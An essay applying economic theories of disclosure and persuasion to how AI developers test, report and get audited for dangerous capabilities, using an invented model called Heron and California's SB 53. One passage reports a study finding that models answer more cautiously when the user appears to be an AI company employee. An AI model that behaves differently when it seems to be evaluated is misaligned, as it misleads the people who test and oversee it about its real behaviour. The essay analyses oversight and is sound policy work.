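*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a product test that is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and hides a bad one by letting it pass for inconclusive. In AI, inconclusive tests are common, and outsiders can't check a company's explanation for a missing result, such as the one xAI gave for one mode of Grok 4.20.

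Developers can also report results selectively, for example by repeating a test and publishing only the lowest score, because nobody outside knows about the other runs. If developers announced each test before running it, outsiders could see when a result was missing, though developers could still try the test informally first.

Readers may also misunderstand what a company does publish. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, studied companies whose investors interpret reports imperfectly. A company with mediocre news can then gain by publishing, because some investors will mistake it for a stronger company. This can push almost every company to disclose, even when disclosure is expensive. If the same holds for AI, developers could publish many safety reports while readers learn little from each.

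### Will a company run a test that could cost it money?

The theories above assume that the developer already has results, but a developer can also choose not to find out what its model can do. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that people who are allowed to withhold information spend too much on acquiring it, and that society benefits if sellers must disclose what they learn.

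In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) reached the more mixed conclusion that either rule can be better for society. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is, and is more likely to do so if it may withhold the results than if it must publish them. Under voluntary disclosure, consumers therefore hear more good news but none of the worst news.

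Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, illustrates the incentive. Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 70% chance of a reassuring result, which brings in $20 million of extra sales, and a 30% chance of a bad one, which triggers duties costing $80 million.

| Rule | Expected gain without the test ($ million) | Expected gain with the test ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may keep a bad result quiet | 0 | 9 |
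| The developer must report the result | 0 | −15 |
| The developer must report, and untested models carry the full duties | −80 | −15 |

A duty to report removes the developer's incentive to test, but a rule that treats untested models as dangerous by default restores it. Anthropic's old policy had a default of this kind for models that the company couldn't place clearly below a threshold. Such a default also burdens developers of harmless models when no good test exists or they can't afford one.

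Developers often suspect how a test will turn out before they run it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* found that when owners know more about an asset than others do before investigating it, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome. Heron's developer might suspect from the training run that a biology test would go badly, and postpone that test while running the others.

There is little evidence that leading AI companies avoid testing altogether. They can't sell or improve a model without knowing what it does, and testing a model's hacking skills is similar to testing its programming skills. The temptation to skip tests should be greater for those with no commercial use, such as long laboratory trials that measure a model's help with weapons.

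Late results are easier to observe. For example, the public learned of Grok 4's model card and Google's extra tests of Deep Think only after the models launched. Once a product is on sale, acting on a bad result means withdrawing the product, so the developer has more reason to explain the result away. But a late report doesn't prove that the testing was late, since writing up results takes time.

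### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what developers say about risk is judgement, such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex did not demonstrate long-range autonomy. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener can't verify. They showed that such statements can still be informative if the two sides want similar things, but become vaguer as their interests diverge.

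Suppose Heron's true risk could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator wants safeguards at the same level as the risk, and the developer wants them 10 points lower. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50, so the regulator can't rely on them.

A cruder statement can be credible. Suppose the developer can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 70. The regulator sets safeguards at the middle of the stated range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer whose model is at exactly 70 wants safeguards at 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it is indifferent between the two. Developers below 70 prefer to say "low" and those above prefer "high", so none of them gains by lying.

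If the developer wanted safeguards only 5 points lower than the regulator did, it could credibly report three categories. If the gap were 25 points or more, the regulator should ignore whatever the developer said.

This could help explain why frameworks use a few broad levels, though developers may simply be unable to measure anything finer. The theory's more useful prediction is that a developer's statements are least credible at the thresholds it would lose most by crossing. Karnofsky reported that the pressure to conclude that models fell short was strongest at those thresholds.

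### Precaution as a costly signal

A company can also back its words with spending. In Spence's 1973 theory, as Milgrom describes it, talented workers buy more education than others to show employers their talent. This works only if education is easier for them. Similarly, a careful developer can prove that it is careful only by doing something that would cost a careless developer more.

Classifying Heron as High out of caution brings duties that cost $80 million. Suppose a careful developer would have spent $60 million of that on security and filters anyway, so the classification costs it only another $20 million. A careless developer would have spent none of it, so the classification costs it the full $80 million. If a reputation for care is worth $50 million, only the careful developer will choose the High classification, and outsiders can infer from that choice that it is careful. If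 the reputation is worth $100 million, both developers will choose it, and outsiders can't tell from the choice which one is careful.

A precautionary classification should therefore be most informative when it is new and requires expensive safeguards. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 probably revealed more about the company than the same decision on Opus 5.5 in 2026, when it already had the safeguards. Even an expensive classification is ambiguous, because a developer can also use it to advertise a powerful model. Outsiders can learn something from it about the developer's priorities, but little about what the model can do.

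*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper about governments rather than companies, distinguishes signals that require a country to give something up now from signals that "tie its hands" by making it worse off later if it breaks a promise. Anthropic's training delay resembles the first kind, and a published framework resembles the second. The paper raises two problems with such signals that also apply to companies. The gains from breaking a promise may grow far larger as AI becomes more powerful, and the people who made the promise may change their minds or leave.

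### Choosing a test that misses some of the danger

The economist Jonas Hedlund points out that the sender already has private information in the theories of Milgrom, Spence, and Crawford and Sobel. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) instead assume a sender who starts out knowing no more than the receiver, decides how to investigate, and must report the result honestly.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge who believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation were perfect, the judge would convict 30%. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. This implicates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed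 the investigation and still can't do better by ignoring it.

An AI developer wants the opposite result, a report that its model is below the threshold. Suppose 30% of models are dangerous, and a regulator allows a release if the remaining risk after such a report is at most 10%. Consider a test that clears every safe model and misses a share m of the dangerous ones. The regulator accepts it if

0.3m / (0.7 + 0.3m) ≤ 0.1

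so m can be as high as 7/27, or about 26%. For 900 models, of which 630 are safe and 270 dangerous, the results are:

| Test | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Share of all models released | Risk among released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Perfect | 630 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
| The developers' best choice | 630 | 70 | 78% | 10% |

All 70 extra approvals go to dangerous models. If the regulator chose 10% because expected harm equals the benefit at that level, the 700 releases give the public no net benefit, and developers keep the whole gain from testing. The perfect test would have given the public the full benefit of 630 safe releases.

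The regulator can force better tests by tolerating less risk. If it lowers its limit to 5%, a test may miss only about 12% of dangerous models. The regulator also requires better tests if it thinks more models are dangerous. If it thought half were, a test could miss only 11% of them and still meet the original 10% limit. But a regulator that thinks fewer than 10% of models are dangerous will approve them untested, so developers have nothing to gain from running a test their model might fail.

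The most obvious reason a test would miss dangerous models is weak elicitation. In practice, the regulator may be worse off than in the theory, because it may not know how weak the elicitation was. If it thinks a test misses 26% of dangerous models when the test really misses half, 135 dangerous models get through, and the risk among released models is almost 18%.

The calculation also requires a stated risk tolerance, and AI companies rarely give one. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Outsiders therefore can't work out how good a company's tests would have to be, even if they know how often the tests fail.

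### When the developer doesn't know either

In most of these theories, the developer knows more than real developers usually do. Except for Kamenica and Gentzkow's, they fit a company with a clear test result better than one that has run every test it can think of and still can't tell what its model can do. Real developers are usually somewhere in between, with evidence that outsiders lack but no firm answer.

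In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but they could still lead a developer's own staff to underestimate a danger, even if no one chose a weak test.

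Two things make it harder for a developer to hide bad results than the theories suggest. People within the company may disagree, with safety researchers wanting the most demanding test while managers worry about the launch date. A developer that releases several models a year also has to consider its reputation if a later incident shows that an earlier report was wrong.

Each practice that looks strategic therefore has an innocent explanation too, and different records would help to tell them apart.

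| Practice | Strategic explanation | Innocent explanation | Useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | A weaker test clears more models | Testers don't yet know how to bring out the skill | Hours and methods, compared with those for commercial benchmarks |
| A missing result | Bad news hides among inconclusive tests | The test didn't work | A list of tests announced in advance |
| Redaction | The passage is embarrassing | The passage would help an attacker | An outsider's check of each reason |
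| Results after release | Sales begin before bad news arrives | Writing up takes time | Dated test logs |
| Precautionary classification | The company wants a reputation for care or power | It can't rule the danger out | The extra cost of the safeguards |

### Requiring tests and punishing false reports

If developers have too little reason to test, a government could order them to. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this would work if regulators knew exactly what information firms should gather, but regulators usually don't. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

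A required AI test would probably leave larger gaps, because the dangerous skills change with each generation of models. A rule could instead specify how much effort a company must put into testing, for example by requiring it to use the same tools and computing power to elicit dangerous skills as it uses to elicit commercial ones. An inspector could check this from the company's records without knowing in advance which skills are dangerous.

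Penalties make dishonest statements more expensive. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million. With a false report, Heron's developer could avoid duties that would cost $80 million. If the state caught one false report in five, the fine would have to exceed $400 million for the expected penalty to outweigh those savings.

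Larger fines for hiding results can discourage developers from running tests. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing or by never acquiring the information. A developer that hasn't run a test can also more easily say in good faith that it knows of no danger. Penalties for hiding results therefore work best when developers must also test for dangers.

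Strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm its product causes, would avoid some of this. Polinsky and Shavell found that disclosure rules make no difference under strict liability, because consumers expect full compensation and firms include the risk in their prices. That argument fails for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

### People who could report a hidden result

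Whistleblowers can give the regulator a way to find out that a company is withholding something, which Milgrom's theory requires. Suppose twenty employees know about a bad result, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. If legal protection covers only five of them and the others stay quiet, the chance falls to about 23%.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law's special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a missing test may not qualify. Other employment laws might still protect the engineer, who may not want to risk a career on that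 possibility.

### Letting someone else choose the test

Government testing can take the choice of test away from the developer. In the example with 900 models, a regulator with its own perfect test would approve only the 630 safe ones. Real government tests are imperfect, but the developer can't choose where they fail. If the tasks are secret, as in the federal benchmark, the developer also can't train its model for them.

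Even when the government tests a model, the developer still decides which version to hand over and when, and it knows which tools would get the most out of the model. Government testing can also leave the public no better informed; the federal framework, for example, is unpublished.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law does not. It instead requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none.

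Illinois has since made audits compulsory from 2028. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures of 2026 that prepare for audits. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars unregistered firms from auditing AI. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed both California bills. The companies may want the credibility of an outside check, or may expect to pass more easily than their rivals.

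Access is a harder problem than licensing. Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that getting a million documents is as useless as getting none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also warned that auditors who work in a company's office and socialise with its staff become reluctant to criticise them.

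Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Some details would help an attacker, so Chiodo's view that any right to redact defeats the purpose goes too far. A second outsider could read the full text and confirm that each redaction had a proper reason, which would give readers less reason to distrust the redactions.

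Payment can also corrupt an audit. Bertomeu and colleagues show that an expensive, unreliable rating can still be popular because companies fear how investors will interpret not having one. A company may even prefer an unreliable rating, and they find that quality controls can reduce the number of companies that volunteer to be rated. AI audits could have the same problems if developers choose and pay their auditors, which is a reason to require good audits instead of encouraging all developers to buy poor ones.

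### Can auditors check more than the standards they are given?

SB 53 follows the approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions and calls for them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) examines how California should put this approach into practice. Carnegie sees the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and concludes that California must strengthen its AI evaluation system and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

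One objection is that verification can't improve a weak promise. If Heron's framework commits the developer only to "appropriate" tests, an auditor can confirm that it ran some and approve a model that nobody has seriously examined. The frameworks give good grounds for this worry. Stelling and colleagues concluded that they work better for a company's own planning than for outside accountability. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving even an internal auditor.

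The objection holds for audits that only compare conduct with a framework, like those in the 2025 draft of SB 53. But an auditor can also establish facts that no framework mentions. It can count how many times the developer ran a test, look for results missing from the report, and compare the effort behind safety tests with the effort behind commercial ones. It could also estimate what share of dangerous models a test misses by trying it on models already known to have the skill. If the test misses 50% of them rather than 26%, a regulator with a 10% limit can refuse the release, regardless of the framework.

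Someone still has to set the 10%. An auditor can't decide how much risk the public should accept, and a developer shouldn't decide it alone. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a public commission to write the audit criteria, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. The version that passed leaves the first step to working groups, whose members will have much influence over what an audit means.

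Few people have the expertise, and they move between developers and outside organizations. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. Such moves spread knowledge, but they make it harder to find an auditor who hasn't worked for a developer and doesn't hope to.

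Yearly audits also come too late for most releases, because by the time an auditor has finished with one model, customers may be using its successor. An auditor can still judge whether the developer's testing methods are sound, but a particular model has to be checked before release, while the developer can still act on a bad result.
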